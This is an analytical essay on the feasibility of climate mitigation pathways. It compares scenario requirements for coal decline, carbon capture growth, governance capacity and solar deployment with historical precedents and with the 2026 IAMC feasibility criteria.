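Vinichenko and colleagues plotted the fuel's decline against the change in demand. They divided the chart into boxes, each 5 points of decline high and 15 points of demand change wide, and scored every box based on the historical cases. A case counts for 1 in a system of 100 TWh, 2 in a system of 1,000 TWh, and 3 in a system of 10,000 TWh.

A case also counts as evidence for easier tasks. If a country cut a fuel by 12% of supply while demand grew by 17%, the researchers take this as evidence that a cut of 6% with no growth in demand is feasible too, even if no country has done exactly that. The score of a box is therefore the sum of all cases with the same or a faster decline and the same or faster demand growth. The scores define three zones, and the researchers set a fourth apart:

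- **Zone A, multiple precedents (score above 10).** This covers declines of up to 20% when demand grows by less than 15%, and of up to 15% when it grows by 15 to 45%. The cases include systems of all sizes and every kind of replacement, including wind and solar power.
- **Zone B, rare precedents (score above 0 but no higher than 10).** Here the decline is 20 to 30%, or slower while demand grows by up to 75%. All the cases are from systems smaller than 600 TWh. Except for British coal after 2007, they all involved a switch to nuclear power or to another fossil fuel.
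- **Zone C, no precedent (score 0).** No system above 100 TWh has done this.
- **Zone D, crisis-driven.** Demand falls by more than 15% in ten years. The only cases come from former Soviet countries after the Soviet collapse.

The researchers treat zone D separately because the scenarios do not include an economic collapse, and nobody would propose one as climate policy. But they count responses to the 1970s oil crises as ordinary precedents, because governments replaced oil while their economies kept growing.

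The boundary between zones A and B is a convention. In systems of 1,000 TWh, it takes six cases to pass a score of 10. The cases also overlap. The sample includes declines in oil power in France, Japan, the United States, the OECD and the whole world, all between 1974 and 1987. These are largely one event, the response to the oil crises, measured at several scales, so "multiple precedents" can mean fewer independent experiences than the score suggests.

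### Coal in Asia and the OECD

The table shows where the 1.5°C scenarios fall on the chart. In high-overshoot scenarios, warming goes well past 1.5°C before large-scale carbon dioxide removal brings it back down. In low-overshoot scenarios, warming exceeds 1.5°C slightly or not at all. The remaining scenarios in each row have little or no coal decline in that decade, apart from one OECD scenario in zone D.

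| Coal decline over ten years | Median (middle half), % of supply | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2020–2030 | 18 (14–20) | 33 | 33 | 2 | 69 |
| Asia, 2020–2030, low overshoot | 31 (25–37) | 6 | 6 | 23 | 35 |
| Asia, 2020–2030, high overshoot | 19 (1–27) | 3 | 14 | 7 | 34 |
| Asia, 2030–2040, high overshoot | 15 (10–19) | 5 | 23 | 3 | 34 |

Two-thirds of the low-overshoot scenarios require coal use in Asia to fall faster than the use of any fossil fuel has fallen in a system larger than 100 TWh. The six scenarios in zone A are not much easier to achieve, because they assume a worldwide carbon tax from 2020, which governments did not introduce, and require a faster decline in the 2030s, for which precedents are rare.

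The only close precedent of similar size for Asia is the OECD's coal decline between 2008 and 2018, which was about a third as fast as the low-overshoot median. The OECD's coal plants were on average 31 years old when that decline began, while Asia's were 12 years old in 2020, so Asian owners have more to lose by closing them. Many Asian countries also mine their own coal.

How feasible the OECD scenarios look depends on the reference class. About half of them have multiple precedents among all 43 cases, but about 90% need coal to fall faster than it ever has in the OECD as a whole, which is the only precedent of the same size. Vinichenko and colleagues lean towards the more hopeful reading, noting that Britain and the United States have both exceeded the scenarios' median rate and that the remaining plants are old. This is a reasonable use of the inside view, but it assumes that the other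 members can follow those two countries at the same time.

Scenarios for regions that produce a lot of gas also contain gas declines with few or no precedents. This is true of about two-thirds of the scenarios for the former Soviet states and half of those for the Middle East and Africa. The comparison with historical cases is more direct here than for Asian coal, because these regions' electricity systems are closer in size to those of the United States or Japan.

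If anything, measuring declines over ten years favours the scenarios by making them look closer to history. Many past declines came before or after periods of growth, so they look no faster, and often slower, when measured over 20 years. Fossil fuels hardly ever recover in the scenarios, so the gap with history is wider over the longer period.

### Pledges to give up coal

Some steps in a pathway are decisions, for which the outcome is a choice rather than a speed. Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues studied one such decision in *Prospects for powering past coal* (2019). Their reference cases were countries that had promised to phase out coal plants that lack carbon capture, most of them through a group of governments called the Powering Past Coal Alliance. They compared these countries' wealth, quality of government and coal sectors with those of other coal users. The countries that made the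 pledge were wealthy, used and mined relatively little coal, and had ageing power stations.

Vinichenko, Vetier and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with 72 pledges in *Phasing out coal for 2 °C target requires worldwide replication*. By then, pledges had spread to countries where giving up coal was harder, and they covered 17% of the world's coal fleet. The pledges would avoid at most 4.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, less than two months of current global emissions.

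A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a country pledges, doesn't need to be normalised, but it does need a different kind of boundary: a feasibility frontier where a country has a 50% chance of pledging. The 50% threshold is a choice, and a 20% threshold would include more countries.

The frontier also reflects both ability and motive, so it shows what is probable at least as much as what is feasible. It can move too, as the spread of pledges between 2019 and 2023 suggests, so the 2019 frontier is not enough to rule out a pledge in 2030.

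Making a pledge is also much easier than carrying it out. To compare pledges with past declines, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell's 2021 article calculated how fast coal power would have to fall for each country to keep its pledge. They divided peak coal power by the latest figure for total supply and assumed an even decline from the peak year to the pledged end date. If coal power peaked in 2010 at a level equal to 40% of the latest total supply, and a government pledges to end it by 2035, the required rate is 40 × 10/25, or 16% of supply per decade. Germany's pledge requires 24% per decade. None of the alliance members' pledges required a faster decline than countries of similar size had already achieved.

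These national plans can also show what would happen if the largest coal users copied them. A summary of the 2023 research from IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, describes a best case in which China and India begin phasing out coal within five years and proceed as fast as Britain did. That would keep the world on track for 2°C of warming, while more realistic assumptions lead to 2.5 to 3°C. The median 1.5°C scenario requires both countries to phase out coal much faster than any large country has done or promised, and gives them a burden 6 to 10 times as large as Europe's.

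### From one country to the world

Even in the best case, China would have to match the pace of a country whose electricity system is less than a twentieth the size of its own. A national record is likely to overstate what a larger system can do, partly because countries reach their fastest pace in different years. The logistic curve shows how large this effect is.

Take two invented countries with equally large electricity systems. In each, a new technology follows an S-curve with a ceiling (L) of 20% of supply and a growth constant (k) of 0.4, so its maximum growth rate is 0.4 × 20/4 = 2 points a year. The second country follows the same curve ten years later. When the first country reaches its peak, the technology's share in the second is still only

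20 / (1 + exp(0.4 × 10)) = 0.36%

At that share, the second country adds 0.4 × 0.36 × (1 − 0.36/20), or about 0.14 points a year. The two countries together add the average of 2 and 0.14, about 1.07 points a year, and their joint rate never rises noticeably above that. Five years later, the first country has slowed, the second has not yet reached its peak rate, and the joint rate has fallen to 0.84.

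The pair therefore reaches barely half the rate that each country reaches alone. If the gap were five years instead of ten, the joint peak would be 1.57.

The coal data show the same effect. Britain cut coal by 30% of supply and the United States by 19% in nearly the same decade, but the OECD, which includes both, cut it by only 11%.

Another problem is that the fastest of many countries usually had better conditions than the world average. A small country can import electricity from its neighbours when it closes power stations, and can hire equipment and crews from abroad when it wants to build quickly, but the world as a whole can't do either.

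A cheap technology or a strong global agreement might make countries move together. Something like this happened after the oil crises, which hit most importers at once and gave them a reason to stop burning oil for electricity. Oil power then fell worldwide by 5% of electricity supply between 1977 and 1987, while individual countries cut it several times as fast, so even a shared shock left large differences between countries. This case doesn't set a limit for coal, because oil never supplied enough of the world's electricity to fall by 30% of supply.

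For a global or regional step, large countries and groups of countries are therefore the most informative reference cases, although few exist. If only national cases are available, their typical rates are a better guide than the fastest rate among them.

### Counting the projects that failed

A sample of historical cases can also mislead by leaving out failures, a problem known as *survivorship bias*. Growth curves exist only for technologies that grew. The peak rates that Cherp and colleagues found for wind and solar power, for instance, come only from countries past take-off, so they measure how fast successful growth is but not how often growth succeeds. The bias matters most for technologies still in their formative phase.

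Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, dealt with this problem by counting failed projects. Today's plants can capture 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If developers complete every project announced by 2022, capacity will reach 0.34 billion tonnes in 2030. But an earlier wave of projects looked similarly promising, and if developers had built all of them, the world would already have 0.27 billion tonnes of capacity, nearly seven times what it has.

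The researchers calculated that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 never came into operation. The failure rate was above 90% for projects at power stations, which dominated the first wave. Current plans are spread over more industries, and applying each industry's record to them lowered the expected failure rate to 76%. For an optimistic case, the researchers used American nuclear power plans from 1972 to 1982, of which 45% failed. They consider nuclear power a close analogue because its plants are also large, complex and expensive to build.

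Capacity in 2030 is estimated as the capacity already running plus the share of planned capacity that gets built. If planned projects fail at the nuclear rate of 45%, current plans give 0.04 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.2 billion tonnes. Projects take about five years from announcement to completion, so nearly everything that will run in 2030 had to be announced by 2025. The researchers therefore added a case in which planned capacity doubles by 2025.

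| Planned capacity | Failure rate | Capacity in 2030, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of 2022 | 88%, as in the past | 0.07 |
| Plans of 2022 | 76%, adjusted for the mix of industries | 0.11 |
| Plans of 2022 | 45%, as for American nuclear power | 0.20 |
| Doubled by 2025 | 45%, as for American nuclear power | 0.37 |

Kazlou and colleagues put the feasible upper limit at 0.37 billion tonnes. In 2030, the median 2°C scenario has 0.3 billion tonnes, which is feasible only under optimistic assumptions, and the median 1.5°C scenario has 0.9 billion. An analyst who assumed that every announced project would be built and that the announced total would double would expect more than 0.6 billion tonnes and might conclude that the gap was closing.

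For later decades they switched to other reference cases, because there are no plans for the 2040s. They assumed that between 2030 and 2040 carbon capture could grow as fast as nuclear, wind or solar power did when each had a similar share of its market. Those rates were 22 to 41% a year, depending on the technology and the starting point, and would bring carbon capture to between 0.95 and 4.3 billion tonnes in 2040. The median 1.5°C scenario, at 3.8 billion tonnes, lies inside this range. But most 1.5°C scenarios get there by growing too fast before 2030, and only 10% stay within the limits in both periods.

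For the years after 2040, the researchers compared the largest yearly addition in each scenario with the peak growth of the same technologies, both divided by market size. For carbon capture, the market is all the carbon dioxide that such plants could capture. Only 26% of the 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios have carbon capture growing no faster than nuclear power did worldwide at its peak, and at most 1% keep it within the peak rates of wind or solar power.

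One scenario in ten meets all the limits, and almost all of these store less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Other scenarios store up to 1,400 billion. When Kazlou and colleagues made much more generous assumptions, with no failed projects and growth as fast as that of flue-gas desulphurisation, the total for 2100 rose to 1,100 billion tonnes. The treatment of failures and the choice of analogue can therefore nearly double the total between them.

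Some, but not all, other research supports their verdict. According to *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, which examines underground storage capacity, most scenarios exceed the limits that researchers have proposed for scaling up injection. Some researchers reply that such levels are geophysically feasible. Both positions can be right, since rock may be able to take in carbon dioxide faster than companies can build the plants and wells.

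Even these limits may be too high, because Kazlou and colleagues count failures only up to 2030. For later years, they use only reference technologies that got through their formative phase and spread widely. Technologies that stalled early have no later growth rates that could lower the estimate. The figures for 2040 and 2100 therefore describe how fast carbon capture could grow if it too spreads widely. An estimate of its prospects would also need the probability that it does.

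## Scoring a whole scenario, including the capacity of governments

A scenario may pass a test for carbon capture but still require nuclear power to grow at record speed, or weak governments to close most of their coal plants. An analyst judging the whole scenario must therefore run many tests and combine results that have no common unit. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for this and applies it to the 90 scenarios for 1.5°C in the IPCC's 2018 special report. The IPCC then used the approach in its sixth assessment report and illustrated it in *Example of multi-dimensional feasibility analysis and indicators*.

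### From model output to flags

Brutschin and colleagues work with the figures that a finished scenario reports, such as wind power's share of electricity in 2040. They sort possible obstacles into five dimensions: geophysical (whether there is enough wind, sunlight and plant matter), technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. They then rate 24 indicators in each decade as a low, medium or high feasibility concern, using two thresholds per indicator based on historical data and earlier studies. Finally, they average these ratings over time and across dimensions. They leave out ecological damage because they consider it relevant to whether a scenario is desirable, not whether it is feasible.

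*Finding a feasible path* (2021), a policy brief from IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Brutschin works, explains the levels of concern. Low concern means the literature documents change at this speed. Medium concern means one could plausibly extrapolate to this speed from current knowledge. High concern means the change is far faster than any in the past and would take something like a technological breakthrough or an unprecedented change in behaviour.

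The table gives some of the thresholds, all for change over ten years.

| Indicator | Medium concern above | High concern above |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind's share of electricity, or in solar's | 10 points | 20 points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share of electricity | 5 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the share from coal with carbon capture | 2 points | 5 points |
| Rise in electricity's share of transport energy | 10 points | 15 points |
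| Fall in total energy demand | 10% | 20% |
| Coal power retired early | 20% | 50% |
| Loss of GDP compared with the baseline scenario | 5% | 10% |

In an invented scenario for the 2030s, wind power rises from 15% to 29% of the world's electricity, nuclear power from 9% to 12%, and coal with carbon capture from nothing to 6%. Wind's gain of 14 percentage points is a medium concern, and nuclear power's gain of 3 is a low concern. Coal with carbon capture gains only 6 points, but that is a high concern because the technology is still at an early stage. The flags don't record how far a scenario exceeds a threshold, so coal with carbon capture would have received the same flag if it had gained 30 points.

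The evidence for the thresholds varies in quality. Brutschin and colleagues derived most of them from their own analysis of data, but they found little evidence on emerging technologies and changes in behaviour. They set the limit on GDP losses by analogy with government spending during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave nuclear power a lower limit than wind and solar partly because research suggests that technologies built in small units spread faster, but the growth records of the three technologies don't clearly support this.

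For wind and solar power, the thresholds are generous. A gain of 20 points in a decade averages 2 points a year, two and a half times the typical national peak for onshore wind. A scenario in which the whole world gains 1.9 points a year for a decade would count as only a medium concern. Brutschin and colleagues say their technology indicators assume ideal conditions for growth. This helps explain why they found few serious technological concerns in scenarios that Cherp and colleagues consider very demanding.

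### The quality of government

Models calculate the cheapest ways to cut emissions, many of which are in developing countries, but don't factor in whether the governments there could carry them out. Brutschin and colleagues therefore added an indicator that compares how well a region is governed with how fast its emissions have to fall.

The World Bank rates the effectiveness of countries' governments and the quality of their regulation, among other things, but only for the past. For the future, Brutschin and colleagues used projections that Andrijevic and colleagues published in 2019. GDP per person, higher education and gender equality in education predict a country's governance rating well. Figures for all three already exist in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about the world's development that underlie most climate scenarios. Andrijevic and colleagues used these figures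 to project each country's rating to the end of the century.

Brutschin and colleagues then set two cut-offs. They compared governance ratings with countries' environmental records and chose 0.6 on the governance index, a level associated with strong environmental performance. The second cut-off is a 20% fall in carbon dioxide emissions per person over ten years, based on what well-governed European Union countries have achieved. A scenario raises a high concern for a region if the region's projected rating is below 0.6 and the scenario requires a fall of more than 20%.

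The rule for a medium concern is less clear. The published table assigns it to regions that score above 0.6 and cut emissions by less than 20%, which is the easiest of the four possible combinations. The table has no entry for well-governed regions that cut faster or badly governed ones that cut more slowly. The medium entry looks like a mistake, and anyone who reuses the indicator could sensibly count the easiest combination as a low concern and the two missing ones as medium.

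A fall of 20% in ten years is about 2.2% a year, whereas van Sluisveld and colleagues' 2°C scenario has a fall of about 5% a year, or 40% in ten years. Most regions will exceed the 20% cut-off in a scenario this ambitious, so whether they raise a high concern will depend almost entirely on their governance rating.

Institutional concerns clearly exceeded those in the other dimensions across the 1.5°C scenarios. They were modest in the OECD but severe around mid-century in Asia, in the Middle East and Africa, and in a group of "reforming economies" that includes Russia. The projections show governance improving in many regions, which makes fast cuts easier to carry out later. In a separate analysis, Brutschin and colleagues found that government effectiveness, meaning the quality of public services and the civil service, was the aspect of governance most closely tied to environmental performance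 in both democracies and autocracies.

The other dimensions looked better partly because the scenarios contain little to test. Few of them rely on large changes in behaviour, and only 64 report at least five of the seven socio-cultural indicators. Brutschin and colleagues are least confident in their result for the socio-cultural dimension.

The institutional indicator measures the quality of government but doesn't account for the time needed to create an institution. Two regions rated 0.7 would get the same flag for the same cut in emissions, even if one already runs a carbon market and the other has no law, register of emitters or regulator. How long agencies take to become operational is a separate question with its own historical record.

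The projections also don't allow for deliberate reform. All scenarios based on the same storyline share one path of governance, so a scenario in which governments spend the 2020s training officials and setting up agencies scores no better than one in which they do nothing. None of the indicators covers agreement between governments. Brutschin and colleagues compare scenarios in which the world commits to joint action in 2020 with scenarios in which it waits ten years, but they do not test how likely such a commitment is or how quickly it could be reached. The indicator also doesn't measure whether an effective government wants to cut emissions.

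### What averaging does to a severe concern

Brutschin and colleagues combine the flags using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. They chose it to limit compensation, where a good result in one dimension hides a bad one in another. They point out that the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, uses the same method.

In that index, a high score is good. The geometric mean gives extra weight to low scores, so a country's weak scores count for more than they would in an arithmetic mean. For example, invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. If a high score means a severe concern, the geometric mean instead gives extra weight to the dimensions without problems.

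The article's main text labels the three levels a, b and c but doesn't give their numerical values. The obvious choice is 1 for low concern, 2 for medium and 3 for high. With that coding, a scenario with four low concerns and one high one scores 1.25 on the geometric mean and 1.40 on the arithmetic mean. The method would then do the opposite of what its authors intended. The table compares this scenario with one that has two medium concerns and three low ones.

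| Method | One high, four low | Two medium, three low |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Geometric mean | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Geometric mean on a reversed scale | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Highest single flag | 3 | 2 |

The geometric mean ranks the scenario with an unprecedented step as the easier of the two. Reversing the scale corrects this. The analyst gives 3 to a low concern and 1 to a high one, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts the result from 4 to return to the original scale. If the original coding already gave higher numbers to lower concerns, the objection does not apply.

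Dilution also affects the comparison between dimensions. The technological dimension has eight indicators, and if the geometric mean combines them too, one high concern among seven low ones gives a score of only 1.15. The institutional dimension has a single indicator, so only the averaging over regions dilutes it. This difference may explain some of its lead over the other dimensions.

Averaging over time has the same effect. There are eight decades between 2020 and 2100, and a high concern in one of them again gives a mean of 1.15 if the other seven are easy. But easy decades after 2050 don't help if the changes required in the 2030s are impossible. In the low-energy scenario by Grubler and colleagues, for instance, energy use changes drastically by 2030, which makes later decades easier. If people don't change their habits by 2030, the later decades will differ greatly from the scenario.

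This bears on one of the main findings of Brutschin and colleagues, that scenarios with immediate action raise more concern early on but significantly less overall than scenarios that delay action. If the coding runs from 1 to 3, their averaging favours scenarios with brief high concern over those with lasting medium concern, which may account for some of the difference. There are good independent reasons for the finding, though. IIASA notes that countries keep building coal plants during a delay, and that scenarios with late action depend more on removing vast amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

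A single score is useful for sorting hundreds of scenarios, but when testing one pathway it is more useful to see the full grid of flags by decade and dimension, with the highest flag reported alongside any average. Brutschin and colleagues provide much of this detail, including charts by decade and region and an online tool that lets users change the thresholds.

### Building institutional limits into the models

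In *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) ran eight models that capped each region's carbon price and yearly emissions cut. The caps depend on the region's projected government effectiveness, and also draw on how fast countries have reduced sulphur dioxide pollution in the past. Building these limits into the models shows how a scenario would change if badly governed countries cut emissions more slowly and others had to make up the difference, which scoring a finished scenario can't show.

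The researchers first measured the effort needed to keep total carbon dioxide emissions from 2018 until net zero within 1,000 billion tonnes, which gives a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Their measure of effort was the carbon price required in each model. Limits on how fast technologies can grow changed the price by less than a factor of two in most models. Institutional limits raised it two- to threefold in the best-governed countries, and both kinds of limit together raised it three- to fourfold. The combined effect is so large because well-governed countries then have to reach net zero earlier and need every technology to grow fast at once. If rich countries also reduce their energy demand and the world electrifies faster, the price in the best-governed countries only doubles.

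Next, they searched for the lowest peak warming the models could reach. Without institutional limits, the most ambitious scenarios have about a 50% chance of keeping the peak below 1.6°C. With those limits, the chance is between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and how strict the limits are. The table shows how much the results depend on whether governance improves.

| Quality of government | Other assumptions | Chance of staying below a given peak |
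|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its 2020 level | Technology limits, no extra fall in energy demand | 30–50% for 2.0°C |
| Frozen at its 2020 level | No technology limits, lower demand | 40–55% for 1.8°C |
| Improving as projected | Technology limits, no extra fall in energy demand | About 40% for 1.8°C in some models, about 75% in others |
| Improving as projected | No technology limits, lower demand, or both | 50–90% for 1.8°C |

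The percentages are rough because the models differ widely. The limits are also uncertain, because they rest on an assumed link between government effectiveness and the fastest feasible cut. Sulphur dioxide may be too encouraging a comparison, since a power station can filter sulphur from its exhaust and keep burning coal, whereas a deep cut in carbon dioxide usually means replacing the plant. On the other hand, the researchers did not let lower energy demand or faster electrification speed up the improvement of institutions. They also did not count the political cost of reducing demand in rich countries.

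Even so, the study strengthens the case for including institutions. Bertram and colleagues conclude that technological limits are no longer the most critical concern, given how fast the key technologies have grown recently. They note that the IPCC's analysis for its sixth assessment report also found that the greatest concerns were institutional.

### The 2026 criteria

The research teams that build these models have since agreed on a common list of criteria, which their association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), publishes online. Scenarios must first match recent history. For example, their figures for coal use and emissions in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 must be within 20% of the recorded or estimated values. Feasibility criteria then flag scenarios in which certain technologies are built much faster or more slowly than expected.

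IAMC's *Descriptions* bases its 2030 limits for hydropower, nuclear and carbon capture mainly on existing and planned plants, because these projects take at least five years to plan and build. For carbon capture, a medium concern begins at 190 million tonnes a year in 2030, which is 5% more than all plants running or under construction plus 21% of the projects still awaiting a final investment decision. This 21% success rate fits the failure rates of 76 to 88% that Kazlou and colleagues calculated. A high concern begins at 458 million tonnes, 10% more than the total if developers completed every announced project.

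Solar and wind farms take less time to build, so their thresholds come from market forecasts. For solar power, the limits in IAMC's *Thresholds* imply that the world had about 1,870 gigawatts in 2024 and that analysts expect it to add about 3,700 more by 2030. A scenario raises no concern if its 2030 capacity is between 4,435 and 7,844 gigawatts, and high concern if it is below 2,941 or above 10,272. The wide range is prudent because early forecasters badly misjudged solar power.

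After 2030, the criteria are based on past growth. The 2040 limit for carbon capture, 4,300 million tonnes a year, is the top of Kazlou and colleagues' feasible range and depends on their optimistic assumptions. For 2035, the modellers assumed a constant growth rate between that study's upper limits for 2030 and 2040, which gives √(370 × 4,300), or about 1,300 million tonnes. A scenario can therefore avoid a flag for carbon capture in 2040 even if the amount it captures is feasible only under those optimistic assumptions.

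In the preprint *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, many of the same researchers collected 1,595 scenarios and tested them against a slightly earlier version of the list of criteria (Riahi, Clarke and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how many scenarios fell outside the thresholds. Depending on the criterion, between 35 and 648 scenarios lacked the figure needed for the test.

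| Criterion | Range without concern | Scenarios outside it | Range without major concern | Scenarios outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power in 2030, gigawatts | 4,350–8,164 | 1,021 | 2,683–10,896 | 367 |
| Onshore wind in 2030, gigawatts | 1,719–2,853 | 626 | 1,220–3,655 | 294 |
| Nuclear power in 2030, gigawatts | 320–442 | 894 | up to 507 | 467 |
| Carbon storage in 2030, million tonnes a year | 44–152 | 1,366 | up to 458 | 489 |
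| Carbon storage in 2035, million tonnes a year | up to 1,300 | 519 | not set | – |
| Carbon storage in 2040, million tonnes a year | up to 4,300 | 257 | not set | – |

These counts include scenarios in which change is too slow as well as too fast. For total wind capacity, the preprint sets only a lower limit, and 315 scenarios raise a major concern because they have less wind power in 2030 than seems plausible given existing capacity and what companies are about to build.

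Comparison with recent history removed far more scenarios than the feasibility criteria did. Only 347 of the 1,595 scenarios passed. The most common reason for failure was coal use in 2025, which in 966 scenarios differed by more than 25% from the estimated 200 exajoules. A scenario would have failed if coal use had fallen by just 7% from its 2020 reference level. After the checks for feasibility and sustainability, 162 scenarios remained. None keeps peak warming below 1.6°C, and five keep it below 1.7°C.

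From this, Riahi and colleagues conclude that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "is no longer feasible", though the world could still return to 1.5°C this century after a peak of about 1.7°C. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the most ambitious group of earlier scenarios as effectively unattainable. The evidence is strong insofar as it rests on the emissions of 2020 to 2025, which nobody can undo. The absence of a scenario from the final set is weaker evidence, because it also depends on which scenarios modellers chose to build and submit.

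The 1.7°C scenarios passed the 2026 criteria, which include no limit on how fast emissions or coal use may fall and no test of governments' capacity. In the three most ambitious scenarios that remain, median greenhouse gas emissions fall from 38 billion tonnes in 2030 to 24 billion in 2035, or nearly 9% a year, more than twice as fast as carbon dioxide emissions fell after the Soviet collapse. A scenario can therefore pass all the criteria and still need cuts that have no historical precedent and that governments may be unable to carry out. Adding the institutional limits of Bertram and colleagues would probably rule out more of the remaining scenarios.

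### Whether the flags discourage effort

Critics could object that such tests are self-fulfilling. If ministers and investors take a flag to mean that something can't be done, they may stop trying, and the slow progress that follows will seem to confirm the flag. Christiana Figueres, formerly the United Nations' top climate official, argued in 2018 that meeting the 1.5°C target largely depends on political will, which would make such discouragement harmful.

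This objection applies more to the 2026 criteria than to thresholds based on past growth. The modellers derive their limits for 2030 from announced projects and market forecasts, both of which depend on what companies expect governments to do. If governments gave up on a target, companies would announce fewer projects, and the next edition would have lower limits.

The researchers reply that the flags show where effort is needed. Brutschin and colleagues say their method is meant to find obstacles and ways to overcome them, and warn that it is not a final judgement on feasibility. They add that what seems out of reach today may soon become attainable. IAMC's *Feasibility Concern* says that crossing a threshold is "not strictly impossible" but would take unconventional growth rates. Bertram and colleagues say their results do not mean giving up the 1.5°C target.

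The institutional results support this reply best, because the research also proposes a remedy. Brutschin and colleagues suggest directing aid towards governance, education and gender equality in the regions with high concerns, as well as towards clean technology. They also show that current aid falls far short, since rich countries have pledged $100 billion a year, while the measures that developing countries have made conditional on outside support add up to at least $3 trillion. IIASA adds that wealthier countries could take on a larger share of the cuts. Bertram and colleagues roughly estimate how much better government would help. With technology limits and no extra fall in energy demand, the models show at best a 50% chance of staying below 2°C if governance stays as it was in 2020. If governance improves as projected, about half of the models show a 75% chance of staying below 1.8°C.

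The reply is less convincing when researchers use flags to remove scenarios. Policy makers can learn from a flagged scenario what an exceptional effort would involve, and removing it also excludes it from the benchmarks that governments consult. Keeping every scenario is risky too, because governments may then believe that a target is still easy to reach and put off preparing for a warmer world. Publishing the benchmarks with and without the flagged scenarios would reduce both risks.

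## How well these tests have predicted

Comparing a pathway with past growth is useful only if unprecedented growth rates are rare. Solar power gives reason to doubt that they are, because leading energy outlooks repeatedly and greatly underestimated its growth.

### Outlooks that missed solar power

Creutzig (2017), in *Guest Post*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, compared past outlooks for solar power with the growth that followed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a key reference for energy modellers, expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but the actual average was 38%. Because growth compounds, capacity increases almost sixfold in ten years at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Even Greenpeace, which had every reason to favour solar power, projected in its outlooks from 2007 to 2010 that growth would slow to between 24 and 32% a year,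 and actual growth was faster.

Creutzig blames the way models handled policy and cost. Germany paid owners of solar panels a guaranteed price and California obliged utilities to buy renewable power, while many models reduced climate policy to a single carbon price. Panel prices fell by about 23% with each doubling of installed capacity, which many models did not properly reflect. Modellers also underestimated the costs of solar power's competitors. The research article behind the post, *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, likewise found that rapid learning and support aimed specifically at solar power had been crucial. When Creutzig and colleagues put the observed growth and costs into the REMIND model, solar power supplied 30 to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with 5 to 17% in earlier 2°C scenarios.

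These outlooks were forecasts rather than comparisons with history, but at least one rule drawn from history failed too. Under Kramer and Haigh's first "law", new energy technologies grow by about 26% a year for two decades. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar output grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. Anyone who had treated 26% as the maximum growth rate for solar while it was still tiny would have rejected a pathway that later came true.

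### Costs are easier to predict than construction

Way and colleagues found an even larger error in cost projections. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, so after ten years it was 80% lower, compared with 23% under the average projection. Many modellers had set minimum costs, and the real cost repeatedly fell below them.

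Way and colleagues prefer to extrapolate past cost declines with Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of everything produced so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

With Creutzig's figure of 23% per doubling, w is about 0.38, because 2^(−0.38) is 0.77. Researchers have tested the method by making roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies from the data available at past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted.

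That record is impressive, but the forecasts take production as given. When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, they fed in the production figures of later years. The method therefore estimates what solar power will cost if the world builds a certain amount, not whether the world will build it. Way and colleagues think the speed of construction probably has limits, but write that "it is difficult to know what they are". They do show that the limits modellers have used so far were much too strict.

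Steady cost declines are also unusual. Adjusted for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A pathway that assumes falling costs therefore needs evidence that its technology is among the minority that keep getting cheaper.

### Two readings of early growth

Researchers who accept that solar power has exceeded expectations still disagree about what its growth so far implies. We Mean Business Coalition's *Shape and Pace of Change in the Electricity Transition* presents an analysis by Grubb and colleagues at University College London that found renewable power was following an S-curve and growing exponentially. *Harnessing the Power of S-Curves*, from the American clean-energy organisation RMI, adds that people often underestimate the steep part of the curve. Readers of these reports would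 expect the fastest growth to come later.

Cherp and colleagues used the same curve but reached the opposite conclusion, because they fitted it to individual countries and found that most had already passed the point of fastest growth. In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they assumed that growth slows gradually after that point.

World output can accelerate for years while growth in the early countries levels off, as long as growth keeps taking off in new countries. We therefore can't infer from exponential growth worldwide that any one country can sustain it, or from national peaks that world growth is about to stop.

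The dispute is about the ceiling. The maximum growth rate is kL/4, where L is the ceiling, so tripling the assumed ceiling while holding k fixed also triples the peak growth rate. Jakhmola and colleagues object to studies that fix the ceiling in advance, among which they list the report by Grubb and colleagues. They argue that early data don't show the obstacles that will later slow growth, so the assumed ceiling determines the result.

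Models that estimate the ceiling from data also have problems. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined several recent models, including S-curve models, and described cases of overfitting (mistaking random variation for a pattern), selective use of data and arbitrary assumptions. They ask modellers to test their forecasts statistically before drawing conclusions.

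### Why early curves mislead

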